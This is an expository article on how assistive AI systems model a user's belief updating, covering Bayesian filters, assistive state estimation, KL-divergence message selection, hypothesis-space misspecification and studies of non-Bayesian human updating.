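# Modelling a user's belief updating as one fixed rule in assistive AI, and the errors that follow

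## Background: helping someone whose beliefs you cannot see

An assistive AI system can help a person by choosing what they see or hear and leaving them to decide what to do. To choose well, the system has to predict what the person will believe after each possible message. The simplest way is to assume that everyone updates their beliefs by the same fixed rule. When that assumption is wrong, the system chooses unhelpful messages and can misread what the person is trying to do.

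*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) introduces the problem with the example of a phone that guides a blind person through a building. The phone recognises objects through its camera and names only one nearby object at a time, because a list of everything in view would overwhelm the listener. The person remembers roughly where things are in the building, so hearing "fountain" narrows down where they could be. The best object to name is often a landmark that is visible only from the user's current position.

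Today's tools often fail to account for this limit. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people, of whom seven had used AI assistants. All seven complained of unreliable output, and long narrations of the whole scene added to the problem. Zhao and colleagues attribute these problems to "sighted-default bias", in which the software describes a scene as if the listener could also look at it, pick out what matters and check the rest. This bias amounts to an unstated, fixed model of the user. They then built an assistant that keeps its replies short and tied to the user's goal. Nine users finished their tasks in 91.7 seconds on average, against 116.7 with Doubao, a general-purpose video assistant, though the new system also handled uncertainty differently, so the improvement cannot be attributed to brevity alone. *From White Canes to Edge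 AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, similarly describes design protocols that filter out irrelevant background and establish each user's preferences early.

### The decision problem

The *state* is the set of facts relevant to the task that the user cannot see directly. For the blind walker, it is position and heading. In one simulation, Reddy and colleagues divided a floor of a house into 1,640 such states. An *observation* is whatever the user sees or hears at one moment, such as the word "fountain". A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states. An *action* is something the user does, such as a step or a turn, and a *policy* is the rule that turns a belief into an action.

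*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard form of such a problem, the partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function gives the probability of each observation in the resulting state, and the reward function scores actions in states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

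Kaelbling and colleagues split the decision-maker into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which acts on it. They explain why the estimator should keep a whole distribution instead of a single best guess. Someone who is lost may do better to ask for directions than to act on their most likely location, and a best guess alone does not show how lost they are. A correctly computed belief also contains all the information from past actions and observations about the present state, so the estimator can discard the history.

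### How a belief changes

For a single observation, the correct change follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s)=\frac{P(o\mid s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{r}P(o\mid r)\,b(r)}$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ before the observation, $P(o\mid s)$ is the chance of observation $o$ if $s$ were the true state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

People also move between observations. The Bayesian filter, which the textbook *Probabilistic robotics* (2005) lays out in two steps, takes care of this. A prediction step carries the old belief through the last action, and a measurement step then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation:

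$$b_t(s)=\eta\,P(o_t\mid s)\sum_{r}T(s\mid r,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(r)$$

The sum runs over every state $r$ the person may have been in one step earlier, $T$ is the transition function, and $\eta$ is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The filter is recursive, so each new belief is the input to the next update.

A corridor has an entrance, a lift and a café, in that order. A regular visitor believes she is at the entrance or the lift, with probability 0.5 each. She walks on, reaching the next place with probability 0.8 and staying where she was with probability 0.2. Her phone then announces "fountain". The fountain is by the café, where the phone's detector reports it with probability 0.85. At each of the other two places, the detector mistakenly reports a fountain with probability 0.1.

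| Place | Before walking | After walking | Chance of a "fountain" report | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Lift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Café | 0 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. One word has raised the café from 0.4 to 0.85. Suppose the phone had said "plant" instead, and that the detector reports plants with probability 0.5 at both the lift and the café and 0.1 at the entrance. The café would then have ended at 0.43, barely above where it started. (These sums treat a message as a report of what the detector found, and ignore why the phone picked that object over another.)

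An agent can also learn from what it does not observe. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent on a row of four squares. It can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but cannot tell the other three apart. It starts with equal belief in those three, and its moves succeed nine times in ten. After it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability it assigns to being on the fourth square has risen from 0.333 to 0.736, because it would probably have reached the goal by then if it had started on the first or second.

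The filter's accuracy depends on the probabilities that go into it. *Probabilistic robotics* lists map errors and people walking through the scene among the things that violate the filter's assumptions, but notes that such filters work surprisingly well in practice.

### The same word, another listener

Now put a newcomer in the corridor. She has the same belief as the regular after walking, but nobody has told her where the fountain is. To her the word "fountain" is equally likely at all three places, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and she still gives the café 0.4 and the lift 0.5. A third person knows about the fountain but makes only half of the change that Bayes' rule prescribes, and ends with 0.625 on the café. (Experiments show that real people do depart from the rule.)

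The assistant needs a user model because the same message changes different people's beliefs by different amounts. Without that model, it cannot predict which message would leave a particular user with the most accurate belief.

Reddy and colleagues found such differences in a video game in which 12 people had to land a spacecraft upright. The players seemed to underestimate how far the craft was tilting, and the size of the distortion that best explained their actions varied from player to player. This evidence is indirect because no one could measure what the players believed.

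An *update rule* is the function that turns a person's old belief, last action and new observation into a new belief. The Bayesian filter with correct probabilities is one update rule, and the newcomer and the half-strength updater each use a different one. The *user model* is the assistant's representation of the user's update rule and, where needed, of how the user acts on beliefs. It is separate from the assistant's own belief about the world. For example, the phone forms its own belief by running a filter on everything the camera picks up, and uses a second calculation to predict what the user will believe after hearing a single word.

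This definition does not fit everyone. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people whose memories of earlier observations fade or change. Such a person's new belief depends on the whole remembered history, and the previous belief is no longer a sufficient summary of it, so a one-step rule can only approximate how they update.

### Which rules the assistant considers possible

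The *hypothesis space* is the set of update rules that the assistant considers possible for the user. It may be small, such as a single number between 0 and 1 for how much notice the user takes of certain objects, or as large as all the settings of a neural network. Given data $D$ on what the user heard and did, Bayes' rule applies to the update rules themselves, labelled $\theta$:

$$P(\theta\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(D\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

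A *singleton* is a hypothesis space with exactly one member. That member starts with probability 1, and because the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule are then equal, it stays at 1 whatever the user does. No data can therefore change the user model. This does no harm if the one rule is right. For example, an assistant that serves only regulars can safely assume that "fountain" means the café. Reddy and colleagues used singletons in two of their four user experiments, where they thought they knew the users' bias in advance.

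An assistant that serves both kinds of visitor can keep both rules as candidates and learn which one applies. Suppose the user wants the café, and turns right with probability 0.9 when she is at the café and 0.1 anywhere else. Averaging these probabilities over each visitor's beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues do in their model of user actions, gives a 0.78 probability that the regular turns right after hearing "fountain" and a 0.42 probability that the newcomer does. If the user walks straight on, an assistant that started with even odds now gives the newcomer's rule a probability of 0.725. Further walks improve the estimate only if the two visitors would react differently to the messages. For example, if both know where the plants are, an assistant that only says "plant" can't learn which visitor it is helping.

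*Misspecification* means that the user's real update rule is not in the hypothesis space. A singleton containing the wrong rule is the extreme example, but a larger space can fail too. Suppose the half-strength updater walks the corridor and the assistant considers only "regular" and "newcomer". She turns right with probability 0.6, which is between the two predictions. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the formula still makes their probabilities add up to one. If the scene is repeated enough times, the assistant becomes nearly certain that she is a newcomer, although she knows where the fountain is.

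Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe the same failure in robots that learn what people want. A person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the goals in the robot's hypothesis space involves distance to the table. Tracking uncertainty does not help, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct. Bobu and colleagues propose estimating both the goal and how closely the person's behaviour fits it. If the behaviour looks nearly random under every hypothesis, the space is probably missing something. They concede that this method can fail when a hypothesis happens to explain the input fairly well, especially in a rich space, because the misspecification then looks like slight noise in the person's behaviour.

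### Why someone walks past the door

A user who walks straight past the café may believe that she is still at the lift. She may instead have been heading for the stairs all along, or have meant to turn and missed the doorway. A wrong belief, a different goal and a random error can all produce the same path.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes people know all the facts would infer that the person wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may falsely believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who searches for a misplaced phone in seemingly irrelevant places. The search looks irrational to anyone who knows where the phone is, but it may be the best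 plan given the person's faulty memory.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) warns against treating human errors as noise, because they are often systematic. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option they prefer, a program that expects only random slips may infer that the person does not like it. Evans and colleagues instead infer beliefs and preferences together. In one of their examples, an agent's route passes near a noodle shop that is closed. If the agent thinks the shop is open, the route suggests a taste for noodles; otherwise, the route is not evidence either way. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) represents genuine slips separately, as unplanned actions that a person occasionally carries out. It also allows for people who confuse one goal with a similar one, which makes the distinction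 between a wrong belief and a different goal less clear.

More data can help separate the explanations. A random slip should not keep recurring at the same door. A wrong belief should disappear once the user hears something that corrects it, whereas a different goal should remain. But this test only works if the assistant knows what would correct the user's belief, and it relies on its user model for that. If the assistant says "fountain" to the newcomer, she may well walk on regardless. An assistant that mistakes her for a regular will count that as evidence that she does not want the café.

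## How an assistant works when it assumes one known update rule

Reddy and colleagues designed assistive state estimation (ASE) to choose what to show a user. In a process called *belief matching*, the assistant forms its own belief about the state, predicts what the user would believe after each message it could send, and sends the message whose predicted result is closest to its own belief. ASE can learn a user's update rule from data or use a single rule that the designer specifies in advance. Reddy and colleagues tested this simpler, fixed-rule version in two studies with people and on simulated users whose beliefs they could read directly.

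### From camera to message

At every time step, the assistant goes through the same loop:

1. It takes in a new observation, such as everything the phone's camera picks up, and updates its own belief.
2. For each message it could send, it runs the user model. It starts from the belief it last predicted for the user, carries that belief through the user's last action, and applies the assumed rule to the candidate message.
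3. It measures how far each predicted belief is from its own.
4. It sends the message with the smallest gap.
5. The user acts and the state changes. The assistant records the message and the action, and starts again.

In symbols, the assistant chooses

$$\tilde o_t=\arg\min_{\tilde o\in\Omega}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(b(s_t\mid o_{0:t},a_{0:t-1})\;\Big\|\;\hat b_H(s_t\mid \tilde o_{0:t-1},\tilde o,a_{0:t-1})\Big)$$

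Here $b$ is the assistant's belief, $\hat b_H$ is its prediction of the user's belief, and $\Omega$ is the set of messages it could send. The $o$ are the assistant's own observations, the $\tilde o$ are the messages it shows the user, and the $a$ are the user's actions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between the two beliefs. The two histories differ because the assistant has observed far more than it has shown the user. The assistant's own belief is already fixed when it chooses a message, so the message can change only the predicted belief.

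The search is greedy, meaning it looks for the best message now without planning later ones. It could therefore miss a pair of messages that each convey little alone but together resolve the question.

The formula does not require the message to be true. The designer can restrict $\Omega$ to accurate reports, or can let the assistant replace the user's whole video feed with invented pictures. Reddy and colleagues speak of "tricking" a biased person into the correct estimate. An altered message corrects a bias only if the user has that bias, so the trick depends on $\hat b_H$ being accurate.

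### Measuring the gap between two beliefs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the assistant's belief $b$ to the predicted belief $\hat b_H$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\hat b_H)=\sum_s b(s)\,\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b_H(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise. If the assistant's belief is right, the divergence is how much more surprising the user's true location would be, on average, under her belief than under the assistant's.

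Suppose a user can only be at the café or the lift, and the phone gives the café a probability of 0.9. The phone can name one of four things. Its filter allows for detection errors, but its user model assumes that the user treats some words as proof, or near proof, of their location.

| Message | Predicted belief in café | Predicted belief in lift | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plant" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 |
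| "tables" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.037 |
| "till" | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| "menu" | 1 | 0 | infinite |

For "tables", the sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, so the phone says "tables". Surprisingly, "till" scores no better than "plant", even though "till" would leave the user almost sure of the place the phone rates most likely and "plant" would leave her with no idea. The formula penalises overconfidence heavily, and "till" would make her all but dismiss the lift, to which the phone still assigns a one in ten chance.

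According to the user model, someone who hears "menu" rules out the lift altogether, so the lift's term in the sum is 0.1 × log(0.1/0). This term is treated as infinite because the logarithm grows without bound as the predicted probability approaches zero, while its weight stays at 0.1. Any message that would make the user rule out a state the assistant still considers possible therefore scores infinity, and the assistant never sends it if it has an alternative with a finite score.

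The order of the two beliefs matters. If the user's predicted belief came first and the phone's second, "menu" would score only 0.105 and easily beat "plant", at 0.511. Reddy and colleagues put the assistant's belief first, so their assistant avoids leading the user to rule out possibilities that it has not ruled out itself.

Zero probabilities are common in navigation, because hearing the name of an object rules out every place from which it isn't visible. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a likelihood, so once a state's probability is zero, no later message can raise it, and only movement can. If the model predicts that the user has already excluded the place where she probably is, every candidate may score infinity, and the assistant has no basis for choosing. A designer can prevent this by giving each state a small minimum probability. But these zeros are all in the *predicted*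 belief. The real user may not have ruled those states out, in which case the assistant is rejecting a good message.

When the assistant is certain of the state, the divergence reduces to one term, the negative logarithm of the user's predicted belief in that state. The assistant then minimises the divergence by making the user as confident as possible in that state, even if the assistant is wrong about it.

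### What the assistant has to know

The formula contains no goal or reward, so the phone does the same calculation whether the user is heading to the café or the stairs. Reddy and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Bühler and Weisswange, whose system chose messages to induce the best action and so needed the user's reward function while it was running. In the full version of ASE, the assistant does ask people after each attempt what they were trying to do, but it uses the answers only to train the user model. When the assistant assumes one known update rule, there is nothing to train, so it never needs to learn anyone's task.

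KL divergence depends only on probabilities, not on the task, so confusing two spots along the same wall can count as much as confusing a doorway with the top of a staircase. The designer can correct this only by choosing which states to distinguish.

The assistant does need a good estimate of the state. When the states are few enough to list, it runs the Bayesian filter, and the designer must supply the starting probabilities, the transition function and the observation function. When the state is something like an image, Reddy and colleagues use a *state encoder*, a neural network that turns the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers. They treat a belief as a bell curve centred on that list. If two bell curves have the same width, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so the assistant matches beliefs by searching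 for the message that brings the two lists closest together.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a near-optimal estimator may be out of reach in real settings. They argue that the assistant's estimate only needs to be better than the user's. That standard is reasonable on average, but the method moves the user's belief toward the assistant's estimate whether or not that estimate is correct. If the phone wrongly assigns a high probability to her being at the café, belief matching selects the word that will best convince her she is there.

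The remaining component is the user model, which in both of the following studies is a copy of the assistant's own update rule with one limitation added.

### Reading a digit one row at a time

The digit study by Reddy and colleagues used 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Participants saw one row of pixels at a time and guessed the digit after each row. The assistant saw the whole image from the start and chose the order of the rows. Guesses did not change the image, so participants got information about the digit only from the rows.

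According to the paper's appendix, the hypothesis space contains only one update rule, which is the assistant's own except that the user ignores any observation containing more than one row. Reddy and colleagues had trained the assistant's encoder, a network, to reconstruct a full image from a sequence of rows. At each step, the assistant tried every row it had not yet shown and picked the one that would bring the user's predicted list of numbers closest to the list for the complete image. It tended to begin with rows near the middle and rows with a lot of ink.

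Twelve people took part, eleven men and one woman, with an average age of 25. Each labelled 25 digits, making 28 guesses per digit. Reddy and colleagues mixed three conditions within each session: rows from top to bottom, rows in random order, and rows chosen by ASE. Mixing them kept practice from favouring any one condition.

ASE clearly beat the top-to-bottom order, which starts with the often empty upper edge. Its lead over random order was much smaller, at 74.2% accuracy against 71.7% (F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < .01). Reddy and colleagues attribute the 71.7% to "the unassisted user", their name for the top-to-bottom condition, but they also say that the analysis used the random and ASE conditions, so the figure almost certainly belongs to random order. They say that the effect was not substantial.

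Even the p-value deserves some caution. The 5,452 in the test result is close to the total number of guesses in the two conditions, which suggests that the analysis treated each guess as a separate observation. But one person's guesses aren't independent. Someone who has decided after ten rows that a digit is a 7 will probably say 7 after the eleventh too. Treating those guesses as independent makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

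The result is also weak evidence that the assumed rule is accurate. Nobody supposes that people read digits the way a reconstruction network does. Inky rows from the middle of the image would help almost any reader, so the assistant could succeed even with a rather poor model of the user. An assistant that had no user model and chose rows at random came within 2.5 percentage points of this assistant's score.

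### Driving with an old picture

The assumed rule had a larger role in the driving study. The same number of people, with the same gender mix and average age, steered a car around a track in a top-down video game. The picture repeatedly updated normally for five time steps (a quarter of a second) and then froze for five. The assistant received the same frozen pictures as the driver.

The assistant also received a signal indicating whether each picture was current. It passed current pictures on unchanged. During a freeze, it predicted the car's position from the last current picture and the driver's steering since then, and drew a new picture of the predicted scene.

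The hypothesis space again contained only one rule. It was the assistant's own, except that the user was assumed to ignore the delay signal and treat every picture as current. If drivers do update this way, a picture of the present moment gives them the right belief about it. The assistant had searched all 28 rows for the one with the lowest divergence, but it could not search all possible images, so Reddy and colleagues used the predicted picture as an approximate solution.

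Each participant had two practice runs, then drove three 50-second runs with the assistant and three without. Reddy and colleagues varied which came first across participants. The score rewarded covering new stretches of road and penalised driving on the grass. Drivers scored much higher with the assistant (F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < .001), and this time the test compared each person's scores with and without it. During a freeze, drivers kept correcting their steering when they had the predicted pictures, but tended to hold it steady when they had no help.

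The participants' ratings are consistent with the scores, but they also show that the help was limited. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I was able to keep the car on the road" rose from 1.67 to 3.75, just below the midpoint. Agreement that the delay made the task harder fell from 6.58 to 4.83.

Unassisted drivers gave an average rating of 6.83 out of 7 when asked whether they could tell that the picture was sometimes delayed, so the assumed rule was wrong about what they believed. Reddy and colleagues defend it as a description of how the drivers steered, since they noticed the delay but could not adjust for it. That defence is fair for freezes of a quarter of a second in a game the participants had barely practised. But an experienced operator of a remote vehicle might have learned to aim ahead of an old picture. If the assistant then showed her a picture it had moved forward to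 make up for the delay, she would correct for the same delay again.

Reddy and colleagues tested simulated drivers with delays of 0 to 20 steps. ASE helped most when the delay was long, and it also made the simulated drivers' beliefs about the car more accurate. But performance with the assistant still fell as the delay grew, because the assistant's predictions were less accurate further ahead. The user model did not limit performance here, since the simulated drivers did treat old pictures as current, as the assistant assumed.

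### A user whose beliefs can be read

The clearest evidence that belief matching improves beliefs comes from a simulation of the blind walker. Reddy and colleagues placed a simulated user on one floor of a scanned house with 34 kinds of object. The user knew every object's location, began with equal belief in every position and heading, and had 100 steps to reach a randomly chosen goal. It updated its beliefs by the Bayesian filter but ignored any message that named more than one object. Reddy and colleagues gave the assistant this exact rule, so the one rule it assumed was correct by construction.

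In the unassisted condition, the user heard the name of a random object in view. Another comparison used randomly generated observations. Each figure below is an average over 100 runs, and the last column shows the average log-likelihood converted back into a probability.

| What the user heard | Reached goal | Steps | Log-likelihood of true state | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random object in view | 0.73 | 70.9 | −1.70 | 0.18 |
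| A randomly generated observation | 0.02 | 100.0 | −20.44 | about one in a billion |
| ASE's choice | 1.00 | 38.6 | −0.72 | 0.49 |

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the user gave to its true position and heading, averaged over the steps of the run. That probability was typically about one half with ASE and less than one fifth without it. ASE tended to name gym equipment, paintings and showers, which are visible from few places, while the unassisted user often heard about walls, floors and ceilings.

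Users given random observations scored −20.44, worse than the −7.40 that a user with no information would score by believing equally in all 1,640 states. Presumably many of the observations did not fit the user's surroundings, and a user that trusts such observations will become confident that it is somewhere else.

The better beliefs in the last row are not very surprising, because when the assistant is nearly certain of the state, minimising the divergence is almost the same as raising this log-likelihood. The success rate is more informative, because the assistant did not know the goal and the formula has no term for reaching it. So when the rule is right and the user acts sensibly on their beliefs, an assistant that matches beliefs can help a great deal without knowing the task. The simulation cannot show how often a rule written in advance will be right for a person.

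### What a single rule saves

An assistant that assumes one known update rule works for its first user from the first message, without training data or asking people what they were trying to do. *MIRROR* (2022), a paper on how robots should communicate with the people they assist, explains that models built by hand from prior knowledge do not scale easily to complex settings with rich observations such as images, while models learned from data usually need many demonstrations before they generalise well. Copying the assistant's own rule and adding one limitation avoids both problems with little effort, since the assistant already has a rule that can handle images.

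Assuming one known rule also saves computation, because the assistant has to calculate only one predicted belief per candidate message. Zhu and colleagues' assistant instead infers both a user's cognitive limits and the current contents of their memory. They find the exact calculation intractable because the number of possible memories grows with time, and each one requires a simulation of the user's thinking. They approximate it by tracking a limited sample of possible users and memories.

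In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a household robot that tracks where a person thinks objects are. The robot estimates the person's path and direction of gaze to work out which objects they would have seen. It then updates a map of the person's beliefs with the same algorithm it uses for its own map, so the two maps differ only because the robot and the person have seen different things. The robot can then point out objects that have moved without the person noticing, if they matter to the person's goal.

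The shared algorithm assumes that a person notices everything in their field of view and remembers where each object is until they see it somewhere else. Someone who walks through a messy kitchen thinking about dinner may do neither. The robot would then say nothing about the missing pan, because it has already marked the pan as seen. Kolb and colleagues measured the robot's accuracy against a simulated person who received the scene directly from the simulator. This tests whether the robot can work out what was in view, but not how much of it a real person would notice.

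### Why no amount of data can correct it

A singleton assistant uses the user's actions only as causes of the next state, never as evidence about how the user updates. For example, the phone has to register that she took a step, and the driving assistant needs the steering to predict where the car is.

Fitting the model would not help. ASE's learning step picks the candidate rule that makes the user's recorded actions most probable, so when there is only one candidate, it picks that rule however badly it fits. Suppose the phone assumes every visitor is a regular, who turns right on hearing "fountain" with probability 0.78, but 100 newcomers pass through and 42 of them turn right. The assumed rule fits these turns very badly, giving them a log-likelihood of about −98, when about −53 would be typical if the rule were correct.

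A designer could watch that number and step in when it gets too low. This would be a sensible precaution, but the designer would have to know what to replace the rule with. Reddy (2022), in *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, doubts that anyone could write down a complete rule in advance, because cognitive scientists are still cataloguing human biases. The dissertation distinguishes between misjudging what an observation implies about the world and misjudging what one's own actions do. The singletons in the digit and driving studies allow for one error of the first kind. They assume that the driver predicts everything else, including how a car responds to the wheel, as well as the assistant does.

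Reddy and colleagues also show, with a simulated reader of digits, that assuming a single wrong update rule can reduce accuracy. They trained the reader to classify digits, while the assistant assumed a reader that reconstructs them. In an experiment of about 10,000 training episodes, an assistant that learned the reader's rule did better than the one with the fixed assumption once it had enough episodes. Few real users would sit through 10,000 episodes, so the wrong rule may still be the better choice at first for a new user.

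### Better performance does not prove the rule

In the studies with people, Reddy and colleagues measured guesses and driving scores but, as in the spacecraft game, could not measure what participants believed. They therefore cannot tell whether the improvement came from more accurate beliefs or from some other feature of the assistance. In the driving game, for instance, the predicted pictures also made the video smoother, which could make steering easier whatever the driver believed about delays.

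Neither study compared one assumed rule with another. The alternatives were raw pictures, rows in order and rows at random, none of which depends on a user model. Beating them shows that the assistant's messages were useful, but many different user models might have led to the same messages. A sharper test would give the assistant two rival rules that lead to different messages and measure which messages help people more. Of the studies with people, only the one on 2D navigation made such a comparison.

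Another option is to ask people what they believe. Kolb and colleagues describe a standard technique called SAGAT, in which an experimenter pauses the task at intervals and questions the person about their surroundings. The answers could be compared directly with the beliefs that the user model predicts. Pausing would matter little to someone guessing digits row by row, but it would change the task for a driver who has to react within a quarter of a second.

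## How people's updating differs from a single rule

Researchers who study belief updating ask people what they believe, usually in simple tasks where Bayes' rule gives a known correct answer. People often give a different answer, but their errors don't always go in the same direction. The errors depend on the person, the strength of the evidence and how they receive it.

### Alternatives to Bayes' rule

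The half-strength updater in the corridor followed the *linear rule*, under which the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the Bayesian one:

$$b'(s)=(1-\alpha)\,b(s)+\alpha\,b_{\text{Bayes}}(s)$$

The update strength α is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who never changes their mind. Psychologists call it *conservatism* when someone updates less than Bayes' rule implies.

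Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, introduced a more flexible rule, which puts separate exponents on the old belief and the new evidence:

$$b'(s)=\frac{b(s)^{d}\,P(o\mid s)^{c}}{\sum_r b(r)^{d}\,P(o\mid r)^{c}}$$

When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Someone with $c$ below 1 gives too little weight to new evidence. Someone with $d$ below 1 gives too little weight to what they already believed, an error known as *base-rate neglect*.

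The two rules differ most when a message is either uninformative or conclusive. Kobayashi (2026) explains in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that an uninformative message leaves a linear updater's belief unchanged, whereas base-rate neglect moves the belief toward even odds. Conclusive evidence makes someone who follows Grether's rule certain, but a linear updater with α below 1 remains less than certain.

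People may also ignore some observations, as Reddy and colleagues' simulated walker did with longer messages. Under a *threshold rule*, a person keeps the old belief unless Bayes' rule would change it by some minimum amount. A person may also forget some observations and apply Bayes' rule correctly to the rest.

Suppose a user is standing still, either at the café or by the lift, and thinks the probability that she is at the café is 0.2. The phone says "fountain", which its detector reports with probability 0.85 at the café and 0.1 at the lift. It then says "chair", which it reports with probability 0.6 at the café and 0.4 at the lift. The table shows her belief that she is at the café.

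| Rule | After "fountain" | After "chair" | Both words in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Linear, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Grether, c = 0.5, d = 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Grether, c = 1, d = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Ignores changes below 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Forgets each message when the next arrives | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The linear rule and Grether's rule with weak evidence give almost the same beliefs here, so ordinary messages would hardly help an assistant tell them apart. Under base-rate neglect, "chair" lowers the user's belief in the café from 0.81 to 0.76 even though it is evidence for the café, because she discounts everything she believed before, including what she learned from "fountain".

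Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whether the words arrive together or one after the other. Kobayashi notes that Grether's rule has this property only when $d$ is 1, and that the linear rule lacks it. Under most of these rules, the assistant therefore has to track both which words it used and how it grouped them.

### Why forgetting breaks the one-step filter

The Bayesian filter stores only the current belief, which is enough as long as the evidence behind that belief stays the same. Suppose two users each assign the café a probability of 0.68. One started at 0.2 and heard "fountain", while the other started at 0.68 and heard "wall", which is equally likely in both places. If each forgets the word she heard, the first goes back to 0.2 and the second stays at 0.68. Their beliefs were identical before they forgot, so no rule that uses only the current belief could predict both results.

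When a user stands still, the assistant can sometimes repair this by dividing the forgotten word's likelihoods back out of her belief. Walking removes the shortcut. The filter's prediction step adds together the probabilities of different earlier places, and the forgotten word had changed the weight of each one. The sum no longer shows what those weights were, so the assistant has to return to the starting belief and work through the remembered history again. Zhu and colleagues express the result as

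$$\tilde b_t(s_t)\;\propto\sum_{s_0,\dots,s_{t-1}}P(s_0)\,P(m_t^0\mid s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(m_t^i\mid s_i)\,T(s_i\mid s_{i-1},a_{i-1})$$

Here $m_t^i$ is what the person remembers at time $t$ of the observation they made at time $i$. The full version also lets memories of actions change. A change in any one memory can alter the whole expression. Each recalculation also takes more computation as the history gets longer, whereas a step of the ordinary filter always takes the same amount.

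Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and then take the matching turn at a junction. At every step, the agent had a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting. At 40%, it learned to look at the object for longer before leaving, and at 70%, it turned back to check again after forgetting. Both habits are familiar, and Zhu and colleagues can estimate the rate of forgetting from them. However, no people took part, so the simulations do not show that human memory fades in this way.

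### Half a Bayesian step

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how quickly people learn how accurate an AI assistant is. The 240 participants, all US adults, worked with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

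To calculate the Bayesian step, Biswas and colleagues had to know how firmly each person held their starting belief. Before each task, they asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 60, and would move to 68 or 48, gives the starting belief as much weight as four earlier answers. The Bayesian step in round $t$ is then

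$$\Delta_t=\frac{f_t-m_{t-1}}{n_0+t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, $m_{t-1}$ is the Bayesian belief before the round, and $n_0$ is the number of earlier answers that the starting belief is worth. For this person, a correct first answer should add 8 points.

Across 3,430 updates, reported beliefs moved 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (standard error 0.06). These updates cover fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds because they come only from tasks in which the participant's advance answers passed strict checks. With less strict checks, the ratio was 0.47 to 0.49.

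The 0.52 figure is not quite the same as α. The linear rule measures each step from the person's own belief, whereas this benchmark follows its own path and can move away from a person who lags behind. The benchmark also depends on hypothetical answers, so people who overestimate how much one mistake would change their mind will look conservative even if their actual updates are sensible. Participants were judging the AI itself, and someone who instead uses an AI's messages to work out where she is may update differently.

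### Reports that do not move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of reports were unchanged from the previous one. The slope over all updates was 0.494, but among the reports that changed it was 0.949, nearly the full Bayesian step. The average of about one half therefore combines many rounds with no visible change and a smaller number with large changes.

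An assistant that knows only the average can predict the wrong belief every time. A user who always makes half the change goes from 0.2 to 0.44 on hearing "fountain". A user who ignores half of all messages and updates fully on the rest also averages 0.44, but she ends at either 0.2 or 0.68 each time.

Many people seem to update in one task and not in another. Biswas and colleagues fitted a range of candidate rules to each person's ten reports in each of three tasks. "No change" was the best description in all three tasks for 17.5% of participants, in none for 52.1%, and in one or two for the remaining 30.4%. Participants were also more likely to change their reports when the AI's result was far from what they expected, which is consistent with a threshold rule.

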